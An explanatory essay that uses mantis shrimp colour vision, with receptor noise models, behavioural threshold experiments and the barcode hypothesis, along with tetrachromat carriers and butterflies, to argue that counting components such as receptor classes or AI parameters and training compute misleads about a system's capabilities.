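# Why counting components misleads about what an AI system can do

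## From a count of parts to a claim about ability

A component count is a tally of a system's parts or inputs that people use as evidence of what the system can do. Zoologists count the kinds of light-sensitive cell in an animal's eye. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers and commentators count the adjustable numbers in a model or the arithmetic operations used to train it. They infer that if one system has more parts of kind X than another, it does Y better. This inference is appealing partly because counting parts is easier than testing abilities. An anatomist can count receptor types in a dead eye, whereas finding out which colours a live fish can tell apart may take months of training, and some of the fish never learn the task.

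A capability is what a system reliably does when given a task under stated conditions, so one lucky or unlucky trial does not establish it. Colour vision is a good test of whether a count of parts predicts capability, because researchers can count the receptor types and measure the capability in the same species. Mantis shrimps, which are reef crustaceans, have up to twelve receptor types for colour, while humans have three. Yet mantis shrimps need wavelength differences of 15 to 25 nanometres (nm) to tell two lights apart, while humans need 1 to 8 nm, according to figures that *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gathered from earlier experiments. These figures contradict the usual expectation, spelled out by a blogger at cogsci.nl, that mantis shrimps "must have excellent color vision" because they have so many receptor types.

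### What a receptor class contributes

A receptor class is a group of sensory cells that share one sensitivity curve. For a cell in the eye, the curve gives the probability that the cell absorbs a photon of each wavelength. The common octopus has one class of receptor in its eyes. Humans have three classes of cone, the cells used for daylight vision, with peaks near 437, 533 and 564 nm. Honeybees also have three receptor classes, but theirs peak near 344, 436 and 556 nm, so they can see ultraviolet light.

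Once a cell has absorbed a photon, its electrical response is the same whatever the photon's wavelength. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. The cell's output can only rise or fall, and a change in either wavelength or intensity can cause this. In an example from *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields*, the middle human cone class absorbs light at 467 nm (blue to a human) and at 582 nm (yellow) with equal probability, so its responses to the two are identical. It absorbs light at 535 nm twice as readily, but an experimenter can cancel that advantage by doubling the intensity of the 467 nm light. A single class is therefore colour-blind, because for any two lights there is some pair of intensities at which its responses match.

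A second class of cone with a different sensitivity curve can distinguish the two lights. The long-wavelength cones respond much more strongly to 582 nm than to 467 nm, so two lights that look alike to the middle cones produce different pairs of responses. But the nervous system has to compare the two signals to detect that difference. Adding the signals gives a measure of intensity, while subtracting one from the other, known as opponent processing, gives a measure of colour. Humans appear to turn their three cone signals into one sum, which carries brightness, and two differences, roughly red against green and yellow against blue. Several receptor classes are therefore necessary for colour vision but not sufficient, as Schnaitmann, Pagni and Reiff (2020) stress in their review, *Color vision in insects*. The honeybee, for example, uses all three of its classes to recognise flowers by colour,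 but its motion detection is colour-blind.

The number of receptor classes in an eye limits how many dimensions of colour it can distinguish. An eye with *n* classes reduces any light to *n* numbers, one catch of photons per class, and so to a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Doubling the light's intensity doubles all *n* numbers, which moves the point straight out from the origin and leaves the ratios between the numbers unchanged. Apart from brightness, then, colour has at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Humans have three classes and so two dimensions, which is why a chart of hues and saturations fits on a flat page. A chart for a bird that uses four classes would need three dimensions.

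The number of dimensions in an animal's colour vision cannot exceed its number of receptor types, but it can be smaller. Most vertebrates, for example, have rods, a receptor type they normally don't use for colour vision. Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003) conclude in *Animal colour vision* that researchers have to establish the number of dimensions from behaviour. The direct test is colour matching. An observer who needs three adjustable lights to match every other light has three-dimensional vision, brightness included. Experimenters have done this test with honeybees, goldfish and pigeons, but Kelber and colleagues judge it impossible for an animal with twelve receptor types.

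Extra dimensions help an animal tell lights apart. Two lights with different spectra look the same if each class of receptor absorbs the same amount of light from both, which is how a computer screen imitates yellow with red and green. Each additional class makes such matches rarer in nature. But the number of dimensions doesn't show how small a difference the animal can see along any of them.

### Noise and the smallest visible difference

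That step is the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a subject can tell apart at a set success rate. For pure wavelengths, researchers write it as Δλ. It varies along the spectrum, which is why the figures above for shrimps and humans are ranges.

In 1998 the vision scientists Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio proposed a model that predicts thresholds from the noise in the receptors. It rests on three assumptions, which Clark, Santer and Brebner (2017), in *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*, set out in general form. An animal with *n* receptor channels codes colour by *n* − 1 opponent comparisons and ignores brightness. These comparisons give zero when a stimulus differs from its background in intensity alone. And random fluctuation in the receptors, with no further loss in the comparisons, sets the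 threshold. For two classes the distance between two colours is

ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| / √(e₁² + e₂²)

Here Δf₁ and Δf₂ are the changes in the two receptor signals from one colour to the other, and e₁ and e₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each channel. In the usual version, the signal f is the natural logarithm of the photon catch, so e is a proportion, and noise of 0.05 means the signal varies by about 5%. ΔS is the number of standard deviations between the two colours. In the model, two colours can be told apart when ΔS reaches about 1.

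Suppose a change of colour raises the catch of one class by 10% and lowers the catch of the other by 10%. The logarithms change by about +0.095 and −0.105, so the numerator is 0.20. With noise of 0.05 in each channel the denominator is 0.071, and ΔS comes to about 2.8, a difference the animal should see easily. With noise of 0.15 the denominator is 0.212 and ΔS is about 0.95, right at the edge. Both eyes have two receptor classes with the same sensitivity curves, and an inventory of classes would list them as identical. (Had both catches risen by 10%, the numerator would have been zero in either eye: a change of brightness alone.)

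The noise in each channel depends largely on how many cells feed it. If the fluctuations in separate cells are independent, pooling them reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so an eye could go from 0.15 to 0.05 by pooling nine times as many cells per class. Dividing a retina of fixed size among more classes raises the noise. In a patch of 1,200 cells, three equal classes get 400 cells each and twelve get 100 each, which doubles the noise in every channel. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* (Green, Guevara and colleagues, 2022) uses noise figures based on the same reasoning for a triggerfish whose short-, middle- and long-wavelength cones occur in the ratio 1:2:2. The figures are 0.05 for the two more common classes and 0.07 for the scarce one.

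Does the extra information from more classes make up for the extra noise? Clark and colleagues derived a formula for any number of classes: take (Δfᵢ − Δfⱼ)²/(eᵢ²eⱼ²) for every pair, add these up, and divide by the sum of 1/eₖ² over all classes. The result is (ΔS)². When K cells in total divide equally among the classes, and each cell has noise s, it simplifies to

(ΔS)² = K × Var(Δf) / s²

where Var(Δf) is the variance of the signal changes across the classes. The number of classes has dropped out. What remains is the number of cells, the noise in each, and how unevenly the change of colour affects the different classes. A new class earns its place if it responds to a change that the existing ones miss. If it merely samples the same spread of responses more densely, it adds nothing to discrimination, and that is on the generous assumption that the brain makes use of every comparison open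 to it.

In real eyes, fitting many receptor types into one spectrum also tends to mean narrow sensitivity curves. A receptor with a narrow curve catches fewer photons, which lowers its signal-to-noise ratio. Cameras with many narrow-band sensors do reconstruct a spectrum better than ordinary three-channel ones, which shows what more receptor types could achieve if the loss of light were negligible. For animals, though, the modelling studies that Schnaitmann and colleagues review, which used spectra from natural scenes, found that colour coding did not improve beyond about five receptor types.

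The noise model fits the spectral sensitivities of several birds, mammals and insects, and it predicts the honeybee's absolute thresholds from electrode measurements of noise. Green and colleagues tested the model harder, using triggerfish and 21 directions of colour change around five starting colours. Thresholds were closest to the prediction near grey and rose above it for more saturated colours. A ΔS of 1 is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the smallest colour difference an animal can see, but it is less accurate for saturated colours.

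### How to ask an animal about colour

Most colour tests begin by training the animal to associate a colour with food. But a blue card differs from a yellow one in brightness as well as colour, so an animal with a single receptor class could learn to pick the darker card. John Lubbock's experiments in the 1880s, in which honeybees returned to coloured cards that had carried honey, didn't rule this out.

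The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch closed it in work he published in 1914, when many biologists thought insects were totally colour-blind. His Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (von Frisch, 1973), describes how he laid a coloured paper among grey ones on an outdoor table and fed bees on the colour from a dish of sugar syrup. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) adds that after training he took the food away and presented the coloured card together with grey cards, in 30 shades at first and later 15. The experiment applies univariance. If the bees went by intensity alone, at least one of the greys should have matched the colour closely enough to attract them too, but they picked out the colour from all of them. The argument requires steps between greys fine enough that one nearly matches the colour,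 which is why von Frisch used so many. His bees also could not learn to tell one grey from another, so they do not seem to have been learning brightness.

Experimenters still use the method. Wang and Marshall offered each mantis shrimp three cable ties, one with a coloured filter and two with grey filters of varying density, and baited only the coloured one during training. For the tests they used fresh ties, so that the shrimp could not find the coloured one by the smell of food.

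A grey-card test shows whether an animal has colour vision. To measure how fine that vision is, experimenters need a graded series of stimuli and a forced-choice test, in which the animal must pick one of several options and its success can be compared with chance. Champ, Vorobyev and Marshall (2016), in *Colour thresholds in a coral reef fish*, trained triggerfish to poke a spot below one of two printed circles. One circle always had the rewarded colour, and the other had a colour from a series that approached it in five steps. From the most different colour to the most similar, the fish chose correctly 86, 87, 86, 65 and 51% of the time, with 270 choices at each step. Guessing would give 50%. By the common convention for two options, the threshold is the point where the curve relating success to difficulty (the psychometric function) crosses 75%, which here falls between the third and fourth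 steps. The 65% at the fourth step was still well above chance, so the fish could sometimes see a colour difference that was below the threshold.

A threshold also depends on the test used to measure it. When Green and colleagues asked triggerfish to find one odd dot among others within 30 seconds, they set the threshold at 50% success, since a random peck would rarely land on the target. Thresholds from different tests are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same species.

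Champ and colleagues also found a small error in their own model when it relied on counts alone. When they estimated noise only from the proportions of the cone classes, the model placed two of the test colours at equal distances from the rewarded one, but the fish were 65% correct on one and 56% on the other. The model predicted the right order once the calculation included pupil size and receptor dimensions, which determine how many photons each cell absorbs. Only three of the seven fish completed the training, so the data are limited, but they agree with the arithmetic above.

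### What people count in AI systems

One can count an AI system's parameters, its active parameters or its modules. A neural network transforms its input through long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers in it that are set during training. Most language models use every parameter to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through a few of them, so its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, are only a fraction of those it stores. A module is any separable part with its own function, such as a layer, an image encoder or an attached search tool. The number of modules depends a good deal on how the person counting divides up the system.

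Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an input to the system and no part of it, but people use it in the same way. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

with N parameters and D training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. So does one with 5 billion parameters and two trillion tokens. So, roughly, does a mixture-of-experts model that stores 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token, because N then stands for the active ones. Three models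 with equal compute can differ twentyfold in stored parameters, and whoever infers ability from a count has first to choose the count.

People disagree about what justifies a claim about capability, and most hold one of four views. The first is that the count predicts capability, based on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size and training compute. The second, more cautious view is that components only set limits, just as *n* receptor classes allow at most *n* − 1 dimensions of colour but guarantee none. The third is that only measured behaviour can justify the claim, and only if the test rules out other ways to succeed, as the grey cards ruled out brightness. The fourth relies on examining the system's internals, because the way its parts work together is thought to determine what it can do, much as opponent comparison between cones makes colour vision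 possible.

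## Mantis shrimps: twelve colour receptors and coarse colour discrimination

Mantis shrimps, or stomatopods, are burrowing predators of warm, shallow seas. Most of the evidence on how finely they see colour comes from one species, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, which grows to about 3.5 cm. Mantis shrimps have compound eyes made up of many small units, each with a lens and a column of eight light-sensitive cells. In most shallow-water species, six rows of specialised units form a belt called the midband across the middle of the eye. Rows 1 to 4 serve colour vision. Rows 5 and 6 detect polarised light, and the hemispheres above and below the midband detect shape and motion.

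In rows 1 to 4, the cells lie in three tiers. The top tier is a single cell that absorbs ultraviolet light, and the other seven cells form the two tiers beneath it. Each tier absorbs part of the spectrum before the remaining light reaches the next, and rows 2 and 3 also contain coloured filters, so every tier has its own narrow sensitivity curve. Four rows of three tiers make twelve receptor classes, four in the ultraviolet and eight in the range that humans see. Their peaks are spaced fairly evenly between about 300 and 700 nm. The midband covers only a narrow strip of the scene, so a mantis shrimp has to sweep its eyes across an object to see its colours.

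### Why biologists expected fine discrimination

The zoologist Justin Marshall described the mantis shrimp's visual system in 1988, and a year later he and Thomas Cronin reported at least ten spectral types of receptor in a single retina. Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014) recall in *Evolution of neural computations* that scientists began to wonder whether the animals had a twelve-dimensional colour space and saw colours that humans cannot imagine. Thoen, How and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A new form of colour vision in mantis shrimp?*, an abstract for a 2013 conference, that with twelve evenly spread sensitivities "one would predict exquisite discrimination". The idea also became popular outside biology. The cartoonist Matthew Inman, quoted in Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You've Been Told*, wrote that the mantis shrimp sees "a thermonuclear bomb of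 light and beauty" where humans see a rainbow.

Some biologists doubted that mantis shrimps see in a twelve-dimensional colour space, because handling twelve dimensions would take a great deal of wiring for a small brain and theoretical work had found little benefit in so many receptor classes. A more modest proposal, based on anatomy, predicted fine discrimination without a twelve-dimensional space. In each of the midband's colour rows, the two lower tiers have neighbouring sensitivity curves, and their nerve fibres end in separate layers of the lamina, the first processing station behind the eye. Elsewhere in crustacean eyes, the same arrangement compares two directions of polarised light. If the midband used it to compare two wavelength bands, each row would work as a two-receptor colour system for its own part of the spectrum. Researchers call this the serial or multiple dichromatic hypothesis.

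The receptor noise model shows why such a pair should detect small differences. Suppose two classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) sensitivity curves with standard deviation σ, and their peaks are d nanometres apart. As wavelength changes, one log signal rises relative to the other by d/σ² per nanometre. With noise e in each channel, the threshold is

Δλ = √2 × e × σ² / d

If σ and d are both 25 nm, Δλ is about 1.8 nm with noise of 0.05 and 5.3 nm with noise of 0.15. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, but the results agree with the published prediction. Arkwright (2022), in *An automated method for assessing spectral sensitivity in stomatopod crustaceans*, gives 1 to 5 nm as the threshold that the dichromatic hypothesis implies for *H. trispinosa*. The large number of classes adds coverage, since four such pairs provide a steep contrast almost everywhere in the spectrum.

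### The 2014 experiment

Thoen, How and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, tested this expectation behaviourally. According to Yong (2014), in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, each animal faced two optical fibres showing different colours and earned food by attacking the one with the colour it had learned. The experimenters then made the other colour more similar to the trained one until the animal could no longer tell them apart. Popular Science reports four to seven animals and ten trained colours. The test wavelengths lay between 400 and 650 nm, and the wrong colour differed from the trained one by 5 to 100 nm.

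When the two colours were 50 to 100 nm apart, the animals chose correctly up to 80% of the time. Below 25 nm they were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. Their thresholds ranged from 15 to 25 nm, averaging about 18 nm, and they did not do well in any part of the spectrum. Cronin, who had helped to discover the receptors, told Yong that he would have predicted much better discrimination.

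Wang and Marshall compare these thresholds with earlier measurements in other animals:

| Animal | Colour receptor classes | Δλ (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis shrimp (*H. trispinosa*) | 12 | 15–25 |
| Human | 3 | 1–8 |
| Honeybee | 3 | 5–20 |
| Goldfish | 4 | 3–20 |
| Butterfly (*Papilio xuthus*) | 8 | under 1–15 |

The ranges overlap, since a honeybee at its worst wavelengths needs a difference of 20 nm, more than a mantis shrimp needs at its best. The mantis shrimp differs in having no region of the spectrum where it discriminates finely. The measurements come from different laboratories and procedures, so a gap of a few nanometres between two species could simply reflect those differences. The gap between the mantis shrimp's 15–25 nm and the predicted 1–5 nm is too large to explain that way.

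Careless guessing at a constant rate would not explain why the shrimps' scores fell to 50% at small colour differences. Something other than colour must have caused errors, because they failed on a fifth of trials even when the colours were far apart. Suppose a shrimp guesses on 40% of trials and gets all the others right. It scores 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, as the shrimps did on easy pairs. But if it could see a 10 nm difference just as clearly, it would score 80% on that too. With so few animals, a true score of 55 or 60% could pass for chance, so the real thresholds may be somewhat finer than the published ones, though they are unlikely to be several times finer.

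The test lights may also have been a problem, because each covered a narrow band of wavelengths, which few natural objects reflect. For her doctoral thesis, *Colour vision in mantis shrimps*, Thoen (2015) repeated the work with step-shaped spectra, which resemble natural colours more closely, and found similarly poor discrimination. In a 2018 experiment that Arkwright describes, *H. trispinosa* distinguished ultraviolet lights at 351 and 378 nm. Arkwright takes this as a hint that discrimination is coarse in the ultraviolet too, but the experiment tested no smaller difference, so it shows only that a gap of 27 nm is enough.

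None of these experiments tested mixtures. The blogger at cogsci.nl asked whether a mantis shrimp could tell a mixture of blue and yellow from a pure green. Extra receptor classes should help most with this kind of task, because they make it rarer for different spectra to look the same. The data support only the claim that mantis shrimps are worse than humans at telling apart single wavelengths and similar simple spectra. University of Queensland's *Shrimp gives insight into colour vision* (2014), the press statement on the research, concluded more broadly that the mantis shrimp "has worse colour vision than humans".

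### The barcode hypothesis

Since the thresholds were far coarser than opponent processing predicted, Thoen and her co-authors proposed what is known as the barcode or binning hypothesis. In this account, each receptor class detects its own band of wavelengths, and the brain identifies a colour by registering which classes are active, without comparing their signals. They compare this to hearing, where different places along the cochlea of the inner ear respond to different frequencies.

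The simplest version is a winner-take-all rule, in which the most active receptor class determines the perceived colour. Two wavelengths that excite the same class most strongly therefore look identical. The rule discards the graded differences between neighbouring receptors, which an opponent system uses to detect small changes in wavelength.

If a mantis shrimp can tell two colours apart only when they fall into different receptor bins, its discrimination threshold should depend on the spacing of the receptors. Twelve equal bins across 400 nm would each be about 33 nm wide. Two lights 17 nm apart would fall into different bins about half the time, and an animal that guessed the rest of the time would score 75%, the score usually used to define the threshold. The average measured threshold is close to this, at 18 nm. The agreement is only rough, since real bins vary in width and a colour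 near the edge of a bin should be much easier to distinguish than one in the middle.

Zaidi and colleagues used the same rule to explain how an animal with three receptor classes can outperform one with twelve. Some cells in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, respond to narrow ranges of colour, much like mantis shrimp receptors. They simulated 279 of these cells from recorded responses to 45 colours, added random variation, and took the preferred colour of the most active cell as the answer. This identified colours fairly accurately, and averaging over cells with the same preference made it much more accurate. Primates have millions of such cells, all supplied by three cone classes through several stages of comparison. Mantis shrimps would have to apply the rule to the twelve receptor classes themselves. On this account, counting receptors compares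 the two animals at the wrong stage, because the number of narrow colour channels that the brain reads out limits discrimination.

The proposed benefit is speed. A brain that reads colour directly from the receptors can skip the comparison steps, which would suit a small-brained animal that hunts by ambush and strikes very fast. Marshall told Yong that the animals might have something like a look-up table for colours, but said the researchers did not fully understand the system. The evidence for binning was still indirect. The thresholds contradicted one particular opponent model, and binning could explain them, but so could an opponent system with a coarse readout, among other possibilities.

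### Low-saturation colours and the effect of captivity

The hypothesis goes back to a 1996 experiment in which Marshall and two colleagues ran a grey-card test on a larger species, the peacock mantis shrimp. The animals learned to pick red, yellow and green feeding containers from among grey ones, but failed with blue. The blue was pale, with low saturation, and excited the receptor classes in much the same pattern as grey. If the animals recognised colours by the pattern of active receptors, that would explain the failure, and other pale colours should also be hard for them to tell from grey.

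Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, tested that prediction on *H. trispinosa* with red, orange, green and blue, each in a strong and a pale version. Each animal was trained on one of the eight colours and then had to pick it out from two greys. On average, nine animals per colour took part, with 36 trials each. Between them, the animals learned all eight colours. Contrary to the prediction, they tended to do better with the pale colours, and the difference was significant for red and blue. The pale blue filter was the same one that peacock mantis shrimps had failed on in 1996. A second species, *Gonodactylus smithii*, also tended to learn pale colours better.

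Streets and colleagues suspected that the earlier animals had failed because of their housing, so they trained more animals to distinguish strong red, green and blue from a single grey. They tested some in natural daylight at a research station on the Great Barrier Reef and others under artificial light in a Brisbane laboratory. The laboratory animals succeeded with all three colours for the first ten weeks, but in weeks 11 to 20 their choices no longer differed significantly from chance for any colour. The later tests were small, with about five animals per colour and ten trials each, so they could have missed a weak remaining ability, but the decline was clear when the researchers analysed the colours together.

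Several things may have caused it. Mantis shrimps can adjust their receptors to the light around them within weeks, and the laboratory lamps had a narrower spectrum than daylight. The red filters in their eyes require carotenoids from food, and the captive animals had a limited diet. They also took part in fewer trials as time went on, so they may have lost motivation. Time in captivity cannot be the only cause, because the animals in the pale-colour experiment had already been captive for at least three months when it began and still learned every colour. The paper does, however, attribute the animals' weaker results on strong orange and blue to captivity.

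The 1996 animals came from a dealer and lived in a windowless room under ordinary fluorescent tubes. Streets and colleagues conclude that these animals' failure with blue may not reflect the ability of their species, and add that the two species may differ. The 2014 thresholds also depend on housing, since any loss of receptor function would increase Δλ. But to explain the whole result, the loss would have to be an unusual one that left the animals able to separate colours 50 nm apart while destroying their ability to make distinctions ten times finer.

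### Grey cards under coloured light

Tests with low-saturation colours had not settled whether mantis shrimps compare their receptors, so Wang and Marshall looked for a test that an animal could not pass by binning alone. They kept the arrangement of one coloured and two grey cable ties, and placed a coloured tent over the tank. Under a green tent, grey and green objects both reflect mostly green light. The same few receptor classes respond to both, and the most active class may well be the same. An animal that relies only on the most active class should therefore confuse the two objects, but one that compares receptors could still tell them apart by the ratio of the receptors' responses.

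The experimenters used freshly caught animals and tested each one under a tent of the colour it had learned, with natural-light trials in between. In the first experiment, 69 animals began training, and the experimenters analysed the 20 that learned the task and stayed above 50% correct in natural light, where guessing would give 33%. In a second experiment, they used darker, double-layered tents and analysed 15 of 40 animals.

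| Trained colour | Natural light, first experiment | Coloured tent | Natural light, second experiment | Darker coloured tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 76% | 40% | 72% | 29% |
| Green | 71% | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Red | 75% | 74% | 69% | 51% |

Green and red animals did as well under a single coloured tent as in daylight. Under the darker tents, red animals did worse but stayed above chance. Green animals' scores also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, though with about 40 trials in each condition the test could easily have missed a real drop. Blue animals performed at chance under both blue tents. Under grey tents, which dimmed the light without colouring it, they scored 84, 79 and 55%. The darkest grey tent let less light reach their receptors than the double blue tent did, so dimness alone does not explain their failure under the blue tents.

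Wang and Marshall offer two explanations for the results with blue. They calculated how strongly each row would distinguish the target from grey if it compared its two lower tiers, and under blue light the contrast was low in every row. That fits the dichromatic hypothesis, which predicts success with green and red and failure with blue. The animals may instead dislike blue as a sign of food. Males of the species display blue patches during courtship, and untrained animals preferred grey to strong blue. The animals were also harder to train on blue, and only four animals trained on blue remained in each experiment, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

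The successes with green and red are good evidence against the winner-take-all rule as the only mechanism, but weaker evidence against a look-up table that uses the whole pattern of responses. If such a table registers how active each receptor is, it can separate two lights by the ratios of the receptors' responses, which amounts to comparing them. Brightness may also have played a part. Under the darker red tent, two of the six pairs of greys led to more errors, and the animals tended to choose the darker grey.

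One proposal is a hybrid, with opponent processing within each row followed by binning of the results. The evidence offered for it is the 2014 discrimination curve, which has four dips where discrimination is better. A conventional system has one fewer dip than it has receptor classes, so the eight classes outside the ultraviolet should produce seven. Four dips, each lined up with the range of one row, would fit four separate pairs of classes. But the 2014 experiment used only ten trained wavelengths, very few for locating four dips.

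Evidence for opponent processing makes the coarse thresholds puzzling again, because binning explained them by removing comparison altogether. If the animal does compare the receptors in each row, the formula above predicts thresholds of a few nanometres. With the same illustrative curves, thresholds of 15–25 nm would require noise of about 0.4 to 0.7 in each channel, many times what is usual in the model. A hybrid avoids this problem only if the later stages discard most of the detail that comparison provides. The wiring allows for this, as Wang and Marshall suggest that the second processing station may mostly relay signals from the first, but it remains a guess until someone records from the cells involved. The experiments with coloured tents and pale colours tested whether the animals could tell a colour from grey and did not re-measure Δλ, so the 2014 thresholds still stand even though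 the explanation for them has changed.

### What the extra receptors might be for

More recent research has made the receptor count less definite. Rhodopsins are the light-absorbing molecules in receptor cells, each consisting of a protein called an opsin and a pigment derived from vitamin A. Earlier work had found 33 opsin transcripts in the eye of the Caribbean species *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*. In *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026) produced 17 of these opsins in cultured human cells and measured which wavelengths they absorb or respond to. Three had peaks at 592, 607 and 615 nm, unusually far into the red for animals. Several tiers of the eye contain more than one rhodopsin, so a person counting its parts could count 12 colour receptors or 33 opsin transcripts.

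Brouillon and colleagues also calculated that, in the bottom tier of row 3, the coloured filters move the peak sensitivity of one rhodopsin from 607 to 687 nm but leave only about 2.5% of its original sensitivity. If the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, this loss raises the proportional noise about sixfold. When the receptor's signal is compared with that of an unfiltered receptor, Δλ would be four to five times larger, all else being equal. Light loss might therefore explain part of the coarse discrimination in the red, but it would not explain the coarse thresholds at shorter wavelengths, where the receptors lack such dense filters.

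The paper nevertheless concludes that the animal "achieves exceptional color discrimination", although its experiments used molecules and models and did not test discrimination in a living animal. It does acknowledge that any use of far-red light in nature is untested. The older inference also survives in teaching. *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives*, a paper on anatomy education, ranks mantis shrimps above butterflies and birds in colour perception on the basis of 16 colour receptors.

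An animal with elaborate colour receptors may also rely on cues other than colour to identify an object. Patel, Khil and colleagues (2021), in *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color*, trained *N. oerstedii* in a Y-shaped maze to find food behind one of four targets (a red or green triangle, or a red or green rectangle). During training, the wrong target differed in both shape and colour, so either cue was enough to find the food. Of 78 animals, 20 learned well enough for testing. When only shape differed, they chose the trained shape more often than chance (P = 0.048). When only colour differed, they showed no significant preference for the trained colour (P = 0.35). When one target had the trained shape and the other had the trained colour, they tended to follow shape (P = 0.054).

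These are borderline results from about 20 to 40 choices per test. The animals had also spent more than a month under artificial light, which may matter given what Streets and colleagues found. The training itself may have hidden an ability, because an animal that has learned a reliable shape does not need to learn the colour. Honeybees trained on a colour and an odour together can fail to learn the colour, though they learn it easily when it appears alone. Patel and colleagues therefore describe their result as a preference for shape in this task, and note that shape is the more dependable cue under water, where distance and depth change an object's colour.

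The main alternative to the speed hypothesis is that narrow receptors help with colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object as the same colour when the lighting changes. Water absorbs red light first, so the light falling on a reef becomes bluer with depth, and the light that a red marking reflects changes with it. Within a narrow band, the light has nearly the same intensity at every wavelength, so the amount a receptor catches is roughly the illumination times the object's reflectance. A change in illumination therefore multiplies that receptor's catch by about the same factor for every object in view, and the eye can cancel the change by adjusting to the background. With a broadly tuned receptor, the factor varies from object to object. An eye that relies on narrow receptors needs many of them to cover a wide spectrum, which would explain why mantis shrimps have twelve without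 any gain in fine discrimination.

A 1997 modelling study supports this idea, and the success of Wang and Marshall's animals under green and red tents is consistent with it. But the tent experiment tested whether the animals could tell colour from grey, and no published experiment has shown that mantis shrimps recognise a colour as the same when the light changes. The speed hypothesis rests on the number of processing steps the animals might save, and no measurement has shown that they recognise colours faster than animals with fewer receptors.

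## When receptor counts predicted behaviour in other animals and when they did not

Researchers have also compared receptors with behaviour in humans, monkeys, butterflies and cats, among others. In some experiments they added a receptor to an animal and tested what it could then do. These studies matter because mantis shrimps might be an exception, and a rule that fails for their unusual eyes could still hold for ordinary ones.

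### Women with four types of cone

About 12% of women carry a gene for anomalous trichromacy, a mild colour deficiency in which the sensitivity of one cone pigment is shifted towards that of its neighbour. The genes for the middle-wavelength (M) and long-wavelength (L) pigments lie on the X chromosome. A man has one X chromosome, so if he inherits the shifted gene, two of his three cone classes have very similar sensitivity curves. A female carrier has the shifted gene on one X chromosome and normal genes on the other. Each cone uses one of the two chromosomes at random, so her retina contains four cone classes. If her brain could compare all four, she would be a tetrachromat, with one more dimension of colour than most people.

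Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, looked for such women among the mothers of colour-deficient children. They recruited 24 carriers of deuteranomaly (the more common form, in which a pigment close to L replaces M), seven carriers of protanomaly (in which a pigment close to M replaces L) and 22 controls. Their main test was a forced-choice version of the Rayleigh match, in which a mixture of red and green light imitates a pure orange. Short-wavelength cones barely respond to any of these lights, so a person with normal vision judges them with two cone classes, and some mixture at some brightness excites both classes just as the orange does. A woman who could use three classes in this range should be able to tell the mixture from the orange at every setting. On each trial the participants saw three flashes, two orange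 and one a mixture, and picked the odd one out. They did this three times for each of 90 combinations of mixture and brightness.

Eighteen of the deuteranomaly carriers took this test, along with all seven protanomaly carriers. Only one woman, cDa29, made no errors at any setting. She also responded faster than the others and did equally well two months later. The other carriers had trouble near the usual match, as the controls did. Jordan and colleagues report the result as 1 in 24, but 1 in 18 is the better figure, because the other six women had only accepted a match on a clinical instrument, which is a weaker test. With so few participants, the true proportion among carriers could be from well under 1% to about a quarter.

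More carriers passed a second test, in which nine of them rated the differences between painted discs. Some of the discs look identical to a normal eye but different to a deuteranomalous one. Four of the nine women, including cDa29, could tell apart discs that none of the 16 controls could. The three besides cDa29 had made the usual errors in the forced-choice test, so they have at most a weak fourth signal.

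The spacing of the pigments does not fully explain who succeeded. cDa29's three longer-wavelength pigments peak near 530, 545 and 557 nm, which is wide spacing for a carrier. But another woman had nearly the same gap between her shifted and L pigments (11 nm) and performed like the controls on both tests, while one of the women who passed the disc test had a gap of only 4 nm. The proportions of the cone types and the way the nervous system processes their signals probably matter too. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012), in *Processing of color signals in female carriers of color vision deficiency*, suggest that signals from the shifted pigment may pool with those from the closest normal one. If so, a retina with four cone classes would send only three independent signals to the brain.

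Men with anomalous trichromacy have the same number of cone classes as men with normal vision, yet they generally discriminate reds and greens less well. According to *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, the M and L peaks are about 25 nm apart in normal vision but 1 to 12 nm apart in these men. In the formula for Δλ given for mantis shrimps, the threshold is inversely proportional to the distance between the peaks, so if nothing else changes, the threshold roughly doubles at 12 nm and is 25 times as large at 1 nm.

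### Butterflies with more receptors than colour channels

The swallowtail butterfly *Papilio xuthus* has eight receptor types, which researchers group into six classes. *Extreme Spectral Richness in the Eye of the Common Bluebottle Butterfly* (Chen, Awata and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier feeding experiments in which the swallowtail distinguished wavelengths only 1 to 2 nm apart in three regions of the spectrum. *Chromatic information processing in the first optic ganglion of the butterfly* describes this as the finest wavelength discrimination of any animal studied. Mantis shrimps have twice as many classes, but the smallest wavelength difference they can distinguish is roughly ten times as large.

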